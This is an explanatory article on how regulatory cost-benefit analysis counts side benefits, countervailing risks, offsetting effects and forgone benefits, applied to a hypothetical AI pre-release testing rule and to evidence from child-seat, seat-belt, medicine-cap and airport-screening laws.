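# Counting indirect and offsetting effects in cost-benefit analysis of AI safety rules

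## What counts as an indirect effect of a safety rule?

Cost-benefit analysis of regulation weighs all the gains and losses a rule would cause, compared with a world without it, and expresses them in money where possible. Governments have long applied it to rules on cars, medicines, workplaces and air pollution, and some now apply it to rules on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety rule is a legal requirement meant to reduce harm from AI systems, such as a duty to test a model or report serious accidents. Officials set out the expected effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives in a regulatory impact assessment, which American officials call a "regulatory impact analysis".

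The simplest assessment of a safety rule would count only the harm it prevents and the money firms spend complying with it. Any other consequence of the rule is an indirect effect. For example, firms can raise prices or withdraw products, people can change their habits, and reducing a danger in one place sometimes increases it in another. Many indirect effects are trivial, but some are large enough to change whether a rule is worthwhile.

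A cost-benefit analysis of an AI safety rule counts the harms the rule prevents as benefits, and useful AI that people lose or receive later as a cost. In public debate, by contrast, "the benefits of AI" are the things AI does for people.

### Baseline, compliance cost and targeted harm

Every entry in a cost-benefit analysis depends on the baseline. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, defines the baseline as the "predicted future state of the world in the absence of the rule". *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the OMB unit that reviews draft rules, lists what belongs in this forecast, including changes in markets, new technology, other regulators' rules, and whatever people would have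 learned to do anyway. For example, if most carmakers are about to fit a safety device voluntarily, an analyst should count the benefits and costs of a rule requiring it only for the cars that would have gone without one.

When a legislature orders an agency to write a rule, the agency could measure the rule's effects against a baseline with or without the statute. For the first rule under a new statute, OMB asks agencies to use the baseline without it and to make clear how much of the result was within their discretion.

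Compliance cost is what people and firms spend on equipment, staff time, and paperwork to obey a rule. It excludes transfers, which move money from one group to another and leave society's total resources unchanged. If a rule shifts sales from one business to a competitor, OIRA treats the shift as a transfer and leaves it out of the totals.

Analysts can easily leave out part of the compliance cost when a rule works by producing information. OMB gives the example of a rule that makes firms collect and publish facts about safety practices. Such a rule makes people safer only if firms then adopt better practices, so an analyst who counts the lives saved must also count the cost of those practices.

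The targeted harm is the harm that the rule exists to reduce. Where that harm is death, agencies usually price it with the value of a statistical life (VSL): what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, OMB's standing guidance on regulatory analysis, shows how to count the deaths. If a rule lowers the annual risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people, it saves two statistical lives a year:

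2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2

If each of those people would pay $10 for the cut in risk (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), together they would pay $20 million, or $10 million for each statistical life. The VSL is therefore a price for small risks spread over many people, not for the life of any known person, and it fits some AI harms poorly.

### Four kinds of indirect effect

In the 2003 Circular, OMB told agencies to consider ancillary benefits and countervailing risks as well as direct benefits and direct costs. An ancillary benefit, also called a side benefit or co-benefit, is a favourable effect that is typically unrelated or secondary to the purpose of the statute behind the rule. A countervailing risk is an adverse economic, health, safety or environmental consequence that the rule's direct cost does not already include.

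OMB illustrated both terms with a stricter fuel-economy standard for light trucks. The standard is meant to save fuel. It also has a side benefit, because refineries process less oil and so pollute less. The trucks may become less safe, which is a countervailing risk. The usual explanation is that manufacturers save fuel partly by making vehicles lighter, and a lighter vehicle can protect its occupants less well in a crash.

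The same standard can have two other kinds of effect, which the Circular's passage does not name separately. A truck that burns less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner may drive further and use up part of the saving. This is an offsetting effect, a response to a rule that cancels part or all of the protection (here, the fuel saving) the rule was meant to give. If manufacturers meet the standard by dropping a powerful engine that some buyers wanted, the engine is a forgone benefit for those buyers, something useful that would have existed, or existed sooner, without the rule. Official practice counts forgone benefits even without using that label. OIRA counts as a cost any loss of well-being that consumers and producers suffer when a rule changes prices or quantities, and OMB calls opportunity cost, the value of what people give up, "the comprehensive cost principle".

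A countervailing risk and an offsetting effect can look alike, but an offsetting effect increases the harm the rule targets, while a countervailing risk increases a different one. When a fuel-economy standard leads people to drive more, the extra driving uses up some of the fuel saved, so the analyst subtracts that fuel from the saving. Extra deaths in crashes are a new harm, which needs its own estimate and monetary value. Confusing the two kinds of effect can lead to double counting. An analyst who predicts the fuel saving from what drivers actually burned after an earlier standard has already counted the extra driving, and would count it twice by subtracting it again.

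Officials and scholars disagree on whether a countervailing risk should be added to a rule's costs or subtracted from its benefits. OIRA lists additional deaths and illnesses caused by a safety rule among the rule's costs. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) prefers to treat costs as the inputs a rule requires and benefits as its outcomes, and to count each counterbalancing effect in the same category as the effect it offsets. An adverse reaction to a medicine would then reduce a health rule's benefits without changing its costs. For a rule that costs $100 million to obey, prevents $300 million of harm and causes $60 million of new harm, OIRA's method gives benefits of $300 million and costs of $160 million, while Robinson's gives $240 million and $100 million. The net benefit is $140 million under both methods, but the ratio of benefits to costs is about 1.9 under OIRA's and 2.4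 under Robinson's. This is one reason OIRA advises comparing net benefits and ignoring ratios.

### Circular A-4 from 2003 to 2025

The current definitions are those in the 2003 edition of OMB's Circular A-4, issued on 17 September 2003. In April 2023, under President Biden, OMB published a draft replacement. The final text, *Circular No. A-4* (2023), was issued on 9 November and rescinded the 2003 edition. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 edition and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in February, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

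The 2023 edition had replaced the terms "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks" with "additional benefits and costs". OMB's stated reason was that effects labelled ancillary or indirect do not differ, for the purposes of analysis, from effects labelled primary or direct. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group in Washington, objected in its comments on the draft that the change affected substance as well as wording. The underlying dispute is over whether side benefits should count as fully as other effects.

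Two other reversals affect how agencies count indirect effects, which often arrive late or fall abroad. The 2023 edition set the default discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future gains and losses, at 2 percent. Agencies now again report results at 3 and 7 percent. A benefit worth $100 in thirty years is worth about $55 today at 2 percent, $41 at 3 percent and $13 at 7 percent. The 2023 edition also told agencies to count effects on people outside the United States in some cases, whereas the 2003 edition focuses on American citizens and residents and has agencies report foreign effects separately.

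OMB's 2023 text is no longer in force, but some of its thinking remains. Febrizio and colleagues note that OMB added a passage in 2023 telling agencies not to leave out the cost of intermediate steps, such as gathering information, that lead to benefits later. OMB's 2025 guidance contains a similar warning and an instruction to include "any important ancillary or indirect effects".

### An imagined rule: outside testing before release

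Suppose a government forbids developers to release a powerful AI model until an outside organisation has tested it, and requires them to repair any serious fault the testers find. The purpose is to stop people from using such models to break into computer systems or make weapons. The table sorts some of the effects such a rule might have, but doesn't cover whether any of them would be large.

| Possible effect | Kind |
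|---|---|
| Developers pay testers and assign staff to work with them | Compliance cost |
| Developers repair the faults that testers find | Compliance cost |
| Fewer people succeed in using models for computer attacks or weapons | Targeted harm prevented |
| Testers also notice faults unrelated to attacks or weapons, such as bad medical advice, and developers fix them | Side benefit |
| Developers outside the rule's reach copy the published test methods | Side benefit |
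| Private data leak from the developer while testers have access to its systems | Countervailing risk |
| Developers cut back their own checks because they expect the testers to catch any problem | Offsetting effect |
| Would-be attackers switch to models that the rule does not cover | Offsetting effect |
| Scientists, programmers and patients get a useful model later | Forgone benefit |
| A small firm abandons a model because it cannot afford the testing | Forgone benefit |
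| Customers buy from a rival while they wait | Transfer, if the rival's product serves them as well |

The baseline affects almost every row. If the largest developers would have hired outside testers anyway, the rule adds little cost for them and prevents little harm by them. Most of its effects then come from developers who would have skipped the tests. An analyst who assumed that nobody would test without the rule would overstate both its costs and its benefits.

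The second row includes repairs because of OMB's point about information. A test report prevents attacks only if someone acts on it, so an assessment that counts the prevented attacks is incomplete if it includes the testers' fees but not the cost of repairs.

Some effects fit more than one row. Suppose people waiting for a new model keep relying on an older one that gives worse medical advice. An analyst could reasonably enter the worse advice as a countervailing risk or the delay to better advice as a forgone benefit, but entering both would count one loss twice. Theft of a model can also fit different rows, depending on what the thieves do with it. If they steal the model through testers' access and use it to attack computer systems, the rule has increased the harm it targets, and the analyst should subtract the damage from the protection. If they sell the model to a competitor, the damage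 is a different kind of harm. The categories help an analyst find effects and avoid counting them twice, but they don't show how large any effect is.

### Who has to write the analysis

In the United States, the President imposes this duty on agencies. President Reagan introduced a version in 1981, and the one now in force is President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993. An agency must prepare a full analysis when a rule may have an effect of $100 million or more on the economy in any one year. Either the benefits, the costs or the transfers must reach that figure alone, because OIRA does not let agencies add them together. The threshold was $200 million for part of the Biden presidency, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* still gives that number. Since April 2025 the duty has also covered independent agencies such as the Federal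 Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which earlier presidents had exempted.

Agencies often fall short of the guidance. Robinson points out that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates and some don't quantify benefits. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that the current administration has weakened the system further while leaving the 1993 order in place. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. That test counts only costs, so it leaves out both the targeted harm and any side benefits. An OMB memo of October 2025 also dropped the analysis requirement for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. Even so, most economically significant rules still need a formal analysis, as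 Leiserson confirmed in *Reforming regulation* in October 2026.

The European Commission assesses the significant laws it proposes, and its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) gives staff separate instructions on baselines and on types of cost and benefit. British government departments also assess their own measures, but they use "indirect" in a narrower sense. Under *Direct versus indirect impacts* (2019), guidance from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks departments' assessments, an effect on business is likely to be direct if it changes the cost of an activity, or restricts or frees that activity, and falls on the firms that must comply. Departments use the yearly net direct cost to business to decide whether a measure is too small for the full procedure, so a rule that mainly burdens firms that don't have to comply with it can look minor by that test. Usage varies enough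 that *Evaluating Costs and Benefits for Regulatory Purposes* (2015), a British research report, covered the British, American, European and OECD definitions separately.

Legislatures are mostly free of these duties. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general American statute on rulemaking, does not explicitly require cost-benefit analysis, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a presidential order to agencies does not bind Congress or a state legislature. The European Commission's assessment covers its own proposal, which the Parliament and the Council can rewrite without assessing it again. Congress could write the testing duty into a statute without anyone having listed the effects in the table. The first official count might come only when an agency drafted a rule to carry out the statute. The agency could then report what the testing duty cost and prevented, but it could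 not reject the duty.

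## How large were the side effects of earlier safety laws?

Economists have measured the side effects of only a few safety laws, most of them about driving. Some were trivial, and others were large compared with the protection the law gave. They arose when a law raised the price of something people wanted, made people less careful, or led them to choose a more dangerous alternative.

### How researchers isolate a law's effect

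Birth rates and road deaths change from year to year for many reasons, so a researcher who compares only the years before and after a law may credit it with changes that would have happened anyway. If some states pass a law and others don't, or they pass it in different years, the researcher can use the states without the law as a better baseline and subtract their change from the change in states with it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no state had passed the law.

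A law that affects only some of the people in a state allows a further comparison. For example, one state might start to require a safety seat for every child under eight, while its neighbour keeps the limit at four. The table shows invented changes, in percentage points, in the yearly chance that a mother of two has another baby.

| Ages of the two children | State with the new law | Neighbouring state | Difference |
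|---|---|---|---|
| Six and four | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Ten and eight | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The new law applies to the children aged six and four but not to those aged ten and eight. Births to mothers of the older children still fell 0.2 points more in the state with the law, perhaps because housing became more expensive there. The researcher subtracts this difference too and attributes the remaining 0.7 points to the law.

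These methods need a comparison group of people or places that the rule doesn't affect. Many AI models are released in every state and most countries on the same day, so a rule that changes how developers build them may leave no such group.

### Price: child seats and third births

Tennessee passed the first American child-seat law in 1978, and nearly every state had one by 1985. The median age limit has since risen from three to eight, according to Fillmore, Hall and Ho (2021), in *Do Car Seat Laws Cause People to Buy Larger Cars?*

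Many cars cannot fit three child seats in the back row, so parents with two children in seats may have to buy a bigger car if they have a third. Nickerson and Solomon (2024), in *Car Seats as Contraception*, tested whether this extra cost reduced births.

Their explanation implies that the laws should mainly affect third births. Almost any car has room for two car seats, which is enough for a second child. It is also enough for a third if one of the older children can use a belt. A new baby fills the back row with seats only when both existing children still need them. Families without a car should not be affected, and single mothers should be affected less, because they can often move the oldest child to the front.

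In the working-paper version, Nickerson and Solomon (2020) used census surveys of about 4 million women. They inferred the years in which each woman had given birth from the ages of the children living with her, which produced about 70 million yearly records from 1973 to 2017. They compared women with the same number of children in the same county and year, and adjusted for the children's ages and the mother's age, race, education and household income. The remaining comparison was largely between families in which the law covered both children and similar families in which it did not cover both.

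Women with two children who both legally had to ride in car seats were 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. About 9.4 percent of women aged 18 to 35 with two children gave birth each year, so the laws cut the affected mothers' birth rate by roughly 8 percent.

Some of these mothers only postponed a birth until the older child no longer needed a seat. To allow for this, Nickerson and Solomon simulated women's lives from 18 to 35 under different age limits, and concluded that about 70 percent of the reduction was permanent. They estimated the permanent loss at 8,000 births in 2017 and 145,000 since 1980, with 90 percent of the 145,000 coming after 2000. In the 2020 version of their paper, the 145,000 is the difference between births under the actual laws and under a uniform age limit of two, and the 8,000 matches the difference between births under the 2017 laws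 and under a limit of three. Neither figure is measured against having no law, but this probably matters little, because such low limits rarely put two children in seats when parents are ready for a third.

Press accounts have stretched these numbers. In the *Washington Examiner*'s *Car seats are contraceptives* (2020), 145,000 became "hundreds of thousands" of children never born.

Car seat laws also explain very little of the fall in American fertility. Nickerson and Solomon estimated that lowering the age limit from eight to four would give the average woman 0.0076 more children. Total fertility fell from 2.12 children per woman in 2007 to 1.73 in 2018, a drop about fifty times as large. From 1 January 2027, California will require children aged 8 to 16 to pass a five-part fit test before they ride with only a seat belt (Marsden 2026, *California's New Child Seat Belt Law*). The commentator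 Katie Miller responded that mandating more car seats was "the fastest way to kill the birth rate". No one has measured how such a rule affects births. Nickerson and Solomon's data stop in 2017, when most states' limits were eight or lower, and many of the children covered by the California test will pass it and need no seat.

### Objections to the child-seat estimate

The size of the estimated effect depends on the controls and the years of data used. When Nickerson and Solomon controlled only for the county, the year, and the number and ages of the children, the reduction was 0.42 points. It rose to 0.73 as they added details about the mother and household. When they used only records from 2000 onwards, which cover women of every age from 18 to 35, it was 0.48. Nearly all the lost births fall in that later period, so 0.48 may be the better guide. A rough proportional adjustment reduces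 the 8,000 to about 5,200.

Their tests of the explanation gave mixed results. Births did not change significantly among mothers of two with only one child in a seat. Among mothers of one child in a seat, births fell by 0.28 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as the effect on third births.

If the laws reduce births because a larger car is expensive, they should make no difference to families without a car. But Nickerson and Solomon's figures imply that these families' birth rate was about 0.8 points higher when both children fell under the age limit. In homes without an adult man, it was about 1.1 points higher. Increases of that size suggest that the comparison also picks up some other difference between families, which could distort the main estimate in either direction. The reduction in births also grew with household income, which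 is surprising if the price of a larger car is the obstacle. Nickerson and Solomon suggested that richer families obey the law more closely or dislike minivans more.

Some parents dispute that a third child means a new car. The blogger jefftk pointed out in *Three car seats?* (2020) that 17-inch seats cost about $50 each and that three fit across the back of almost any car. In *Car Seats Three Across* (2021), the same blogger did this in a 2013 Honda Fit, a small hatchback. But a parent who has never heard of narrow seats will still think a new car is necessary.

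Vehicle ownership data suggest that many parents think child seats crowd the back row, but they don't show that this crowding prevents births. Fillmore and colleagues compared households with two or three children to households with none, in states with and without a child-seat law. The laws raised the share of households owning a larger vehicle by 8 to 10 percentage points more among those with children than among the childless. The paper is an unfinished draft with some cost figures left blank, and Fillmore and colleagues found no matching rise in the total number of large vehicles in a state.

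Growing anxiety about children's safety could also have produced both stricter laws and smaller families. But Nickerson and Solomon's method removes any trend shared by all mothers of two in a county, so the anxiety would have to reduce births specifically among women whose children both fall under the limit. This makes it a weak explanation for the central result. A bigger concern is that no other team appears to have replicated the birth estimate.

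### How many deaths child-seat laws prevented

Nickerson and Solomon estimated that the laws prevented 57 child deaths in 2017. They used federal crash records to compare death rates between children under the age limit and older children, across states and years. The estimate of 57 came from looking at children up to eight with their fullest set of controls. With the same controls, including children up to fourteen lowered it to 40. They reached 140 by accepting every favourable estimate and setting every unfavourable one to zero. In most versions of the analysis, they could not rule out that the laws saved nobody.

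They also found that between 1978 and 2017, crash deaths among American children aged eight and under fell by 73 percent, while those among children aged nine to twelve, whom the laws barely covered, fell by 72 percent.

Steven Levitt's 2008 study of American crash data found that child seats did not prevent significantly more deaths than ordinary seat belts among children aged two to six. *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)* (Jones and Ziebarth, 2014) reproduced his results almost exactly and found the same pattern in data up to 2011.

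The two economists also studied the age limits, using fatal crashes from 1975 to 2011. Stricter limits led many parents to switch from belts to seats, but the share of children with no restraint at all barely changed, according to Ohio State University, where Jones works. The laws saved between 1 and 39 children a year. Using the upper estimate, Jones and Ziebarth valued the lives saved at $390 million a year and subtracted that from the $767 million spent on seats, for a net cost of $377 million. That calculation leaves out the larger cars, the births and any reduction in injuries.

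Leaving out non-fatal injuries could matter. *Effectiveness of Belt Positioning Booster Seats* (Arbogast and colleagues, 2009) found that children aged four to eight in boosters were 45 percent less likely to suffer a non-fatal injury than children wearing only a belt. Part of that gap may exist because cautious parents are more likely both to buy boosters and to drive carefully. Findings that favour child seats can also be fragile, because serious crashes involving small children are rare. Retraction Watch (2017) reported that the journal *Injury Prevention* planned to retract an influential study of rear-facing seats after its authors reanalysed the data and found a smaller advantage. One of them, Marilyn Bull, said the data lacked the statistical power to show how much better those seats were.

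Nickerson and Solomon divided births lost by deaths prevented and obtained a ratio of between 57 and 141. The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of deaths prevented, and the true number could be close to zero. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that promotes marriage and family life, objected to the comparison on the grounds that preventing a birth is not morally equivalent to causing a death. A lost birth is still a forgone benefit to parents who wanted a third child, though it may not be possible to measure that loss in money.

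### Behaviour: safer cars and seat belts

Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* recounts how the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter American law on drug approval had done far more harm through delay than good. A safety device can also change how careful people are. Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) examined the federal standards that required seat belts and other protective devices in new cars.

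Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the safety devices that the auto standards required. Peltzman used the years before regulation to estimate how the death rate moved with economic and other conditions, then projected the rate for later years without the standards. The actual rate was about the same as the projected one. His firmest conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

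Peltzman explained this by arguing that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as saving time. A device that makes crashes more survivable makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, so people drive faster and crash more often. The car's occupants still gain some protection, but pedestrians gain none and face more dangerous traffic. Economists now call this response the Peltzman effect.

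Critics challenged Peltzman's evidence more than his logic. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them unstable. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, and noted that his comparison across states disagreed with his comparison across years. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research finding that seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths.

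Economists who repeated Peltzman's analysis found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used trends over time and found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices was far larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

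Seat-belt laws allowed a much better test because American states adopted them at different times from December 1984 onwards. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used records of belt use and road deaths for every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and analysed deaths inside and outside cars separately. Belts cannot protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so any effect of the laws on their deaths must come from changes in how people drive.

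People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can link belt use to more deaths even if belts save lives. Cohen and Einav argued that this probably explained why some earlier economists had found that belt use increased deaths. To avoid this problem, they first estimated how much belt laws raised belt use. The increase was about 22 percentage points when police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt, and about 11 when they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. They then measured how deaths responded to the increase caused by the laws. The method fails if states passed belt laws because their roads were becoming more dangerous, but permanent differences between states and nationwide changes do not affect it.

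They found that belt use saved occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The higher figure assumes that each percentage point saves 136 lives. The lower figure comes from a version of the model in which each 1 percent increase in belt use cuts occupant deaths by 0.13 percent. A rise from 68 to 90 percent is an increase of about 32 percent, so occupant deaths would fall by about 4 percent, or 1,500 out of 35,000.

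The federal road-safety agency had predicted that the same increase would save 5,536 lives. A regulator who relied on that figure would have overstated the benefit by a factor of about two to four, even though Cohen and Einav found no sign that drivers had become more careless. One likely reason, which laboratory tests of belts cannot detect, is that people who start wearing belts only because of a law differ from those who already wore them.

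Cohen and Einav's estimate of how many occupants were saved already reflects any careless driving the laws caused, just as fuel savings measured after an earlier standard already reflect any extra driving. An analyst who uses the estimate should therefore deduct only the harm to people outside the car.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated this study with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Most tests again showed no increase in deaths outside the car. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger. This is the best modern evidence for a Peltzman effect from belt laws, though it disappears without the weighting,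 and reasonable researchers differ on whether to weight.

When states adopt a law in different years, the usual regression sometimes compares states that have just passed it with states that already have it. This biases the estimate if the law's effect grows over time. Anderson and colleagues also used a newer method that avoids this problem. They found that the stronger laws still saved lives, but the estimated effect of the weaker ones shrank to almost nothing. Nickerson and Solomon's 2020 estimate of births may be biased in the same way, because it uses the older kind of regression and states that raised their age limits in different years.

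### Behaviour: child-resistant medicine caps

In 1972 American regulators began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. W. Kip Viscusi, in *The Lulling Effect* (1984), compared child poisonings before and after the requirement and found no drop in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps. Poisonings from other painkillers rose, and he attributed about 3,500 extra cases a year among children under five to the regulation. He suggested that some parents left bottles open because the caps were so awkward, while others trusted the caps and became careless about where they kept medicine.

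Viscusi's study has the same weakness as Peltzman's. It compares periods of time without a control group of families the rule did not affect, and painkillers other than aspirin became much more popular over those years. The findings on deaths differ from those on poisonings. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the packaging rules, estimated that the caps on prescription medicines prevented about 460 child deaths between 1974 and 1992, up to 45 percent of those that would otherwise have occurred. His estimate also depends on a projection of past trends. The two studies could both be right if caps prevent some of the worst poisonings while parents' carelessness leads to more mild ones, but neither study tests that.

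### Substitution: airport screening and the road

Driving a given distance is much more dangerous than flying it, so a rule that makes flying less convenient can increase road deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required airports to screen all checked bags. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) estimated the effect of this screening using differences in when airports introduced it. They found that it reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent overall and about 9 percent on flights from the fifty busiest airports. Some of those passengers drove instead, and the researchers calculated that about 129 people died in road accidents in the last three months of 2002 as a result.

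The fall in passengers is a more trustworthy finding than the 129 deaths. The fall comes from a comparison between airports, but the researchers derived the deaths by assuming how many of the lost passengers drove instead and how dangerous their journeys were.

Researchers studying baggage screening also had to separate the effect of its inconvenience from the effect of fear of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), estimated that about 350 more people than usual died on American roads in the last three months of 2001, when many travellers were afraid to fly. Most airports had not yet started screening every bag, so a researcher who compared traffic before and after the attacks would blame the screening rule for deaths that fear had caused.

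Road deaths caused by screening are a countervailing risk because the rule was meant to prevent terrorism. To compare the two risks, an analyst would need to know how many attacks the screening prevented, which no one can observe. If 129 road deaths a quarter had continued for a year, the screening would have had to prevent attacks killing about 500 people to offset them.

### How often side effects cancelled the protection

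| Law | Study | Protection | Side effect | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car design standards | Peltzman | Some occupants saved | More pedestrian deaths | Complete |
| Car design standards | Crandall and Graham | Large | Some riskier driving | Partial |
| Car design standards | Garbacz | Significant | Little or none | Almost nil |
| Seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav | Fewer occupant deaths | None detected | Nil |
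| Stronger seat-belt laws | Anderson and colleagues | 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths | None in most tests | Nil, perhaps partial |
| Aspirin caps | Viscusi | None detected | About 3,500 extra poisonings a year | More than complete |
| Child-seat laws | Nickerson and Solomon | About 57 deaths prevented in 2017 | About 8,000 fewer births in 2017 | A different kind of loss |
| Baggage screening | Blalock and colleagues | Unknown | About 129 road deaths in one quarter | Unknown |

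Both complete offsets come from studies that compared one period with another and had no comparison group unaffected by the law. The seat-belt studies compared states and found almost no offset. This suggests that careless behaviour usually cancels only a small part of a safety law's protection, at least on the roads. But a burden that falls on people whether or not they change how carefully they behave can do more harm than carelessness. The child-seat estimate also compares states, and its side effect is far larger than the protection.

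The individual findings are also less settled than they look in a table. Cohen and Einav listed earlier work on seat belt laws in which some teams had found more pedestrian deaths or more accidents overall. One economist, Garbacz, had reached different answers in different papers.

Journals could distort this record by preferring striking results. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from the planning stage and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) found that papers whose results fail to replicate are cited more often than papers whose results hold up, and suggested that reviewers may relax their standards for interesting results. Neither study covered safety laws.

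The literature on safety laws only partly fits the suspicion that surprising findings become famous and then fail to hold up, while findings of no effect are ignored. Peltzman's surprising claim did become famous, and it weakened when others re-examined it. But Levitt's claim that seat belts protect children over two from death as well as child seats do was also surprising, and it held up. The replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes open research, records one successful replication of Levitt's paper and one of Cohen and Einav's, which found that belt laws had no detectable side effect. Researchers also paid attention to Cohen and Einav's paper. Anderson and colleagues counted more than 400 citations of it, against a combined 321 for two well-known traffic-safety papers by Levitt and his co-author and the replications of those papers.

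The choice of which laws to study probably causes a stronger distortion. Economists look for side effects in laws where they already suspect one, so the average published estimate would exaggerate the side effects of a typical safety law. Their suspicions are also a poor guide to which laws have large effects. In 2020, more than forty years after the first child-seat law, Nickerson and Solomon circulated their estimate of the births lost because of such laws.

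## What can the value of a statistical life price, and what can it not?

The child-seat studies measured deaths prevented, births lost and money spent. A cost-benefit analysis needs all three in one unit. American agencies have a standard dollar value for preventing a death, the VSL, but none for a birth that never happens. Whether child-seat laws pass a cost-benefit test depends mostly on how an analyst values those births.

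### Wages, purchases and surveys

Most estimates of the VSL come from the labour market. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need the same skills, because employers would otherwise struggle to fill them. Economists compare the pay of many workers with the death rates in their occupations and industries, adjust for education, experience and other things that affect wages, and attribute the remaining difference to risk. The extra risk in these studies is usually near one in 10,000 a year. If workers earn $1,000 a year more for bearing an extra risk of that size, the VSL is the premium divided by the risk:

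$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

Ten thousand such workers receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies.

Other estimates come from what people pay for safety products, such as smoke detectors, and from surveys that ask what they would pay. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its figure on 26 studies, 21 using wages and five using surveys, according to its *Mortality Risk Valuation*.

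Every method of estimating the value of a statistical life has weaknesses. Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could find other work. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or remote as well, so part of the extra pay may compensate for that. People who take these jobs may also mind danger less than the average person a safety rule protects. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and many find it hard to tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in 10,000.

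### The values agencies use in 2026

Each agency chooses its own value of a statistical life. The 2003 Circular notes that academic estimates run from $1 million to $10 million but recommends no particular value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. For deaths prevented in 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Department of Transportation's current figure is $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which inflation alone would raise to nearly $12 million today.

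HHS and DOT also raise their values as real incomes grow, because richer people pay more for safety. HHS's central figure reaches $15.6 million for deaths prevented in 2035, before discounting. A rich American would pay more than a poor one to avoid the same risk, but the agencies use one value for both. Kniesner and Viscusi's *The Value of a Statistical Life* reports that estimates for other countries are generally lower than American ones because incomes there are lower. A regulator counting deaths that an AI rule prevents abroad would have to decide whether to use a lower value for them.

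Attempts to vary the value by age have gone badly. In 2003 the EPA used a lower value for people over 65 in one analysis, and the public outcry discouraged other agencies from doing the same. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a doubled value for children, $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Commission objected that the doubling rested on only four surveys, some of which covered parents in Milan and Orlando, and that all four asked about illness, not product accidents. The value of a young person's life would also have halved on their eighteenth birthday. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research the Commission had relied on, had told it that the ratio was uncertain.

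Agencies can give children more weight indirectly by valuing years of life. HHS divides its VSL by a 40-year-old's remaining years, discounted at 3 percent, and gets $611,000 per year of life. A five-year-old has about 74 years left, or between 29 and 30 after discounting, so the child's death would count as about $18 million. At 7 percent the same method gives less than $15 million, because the later decades count for almost nothing.

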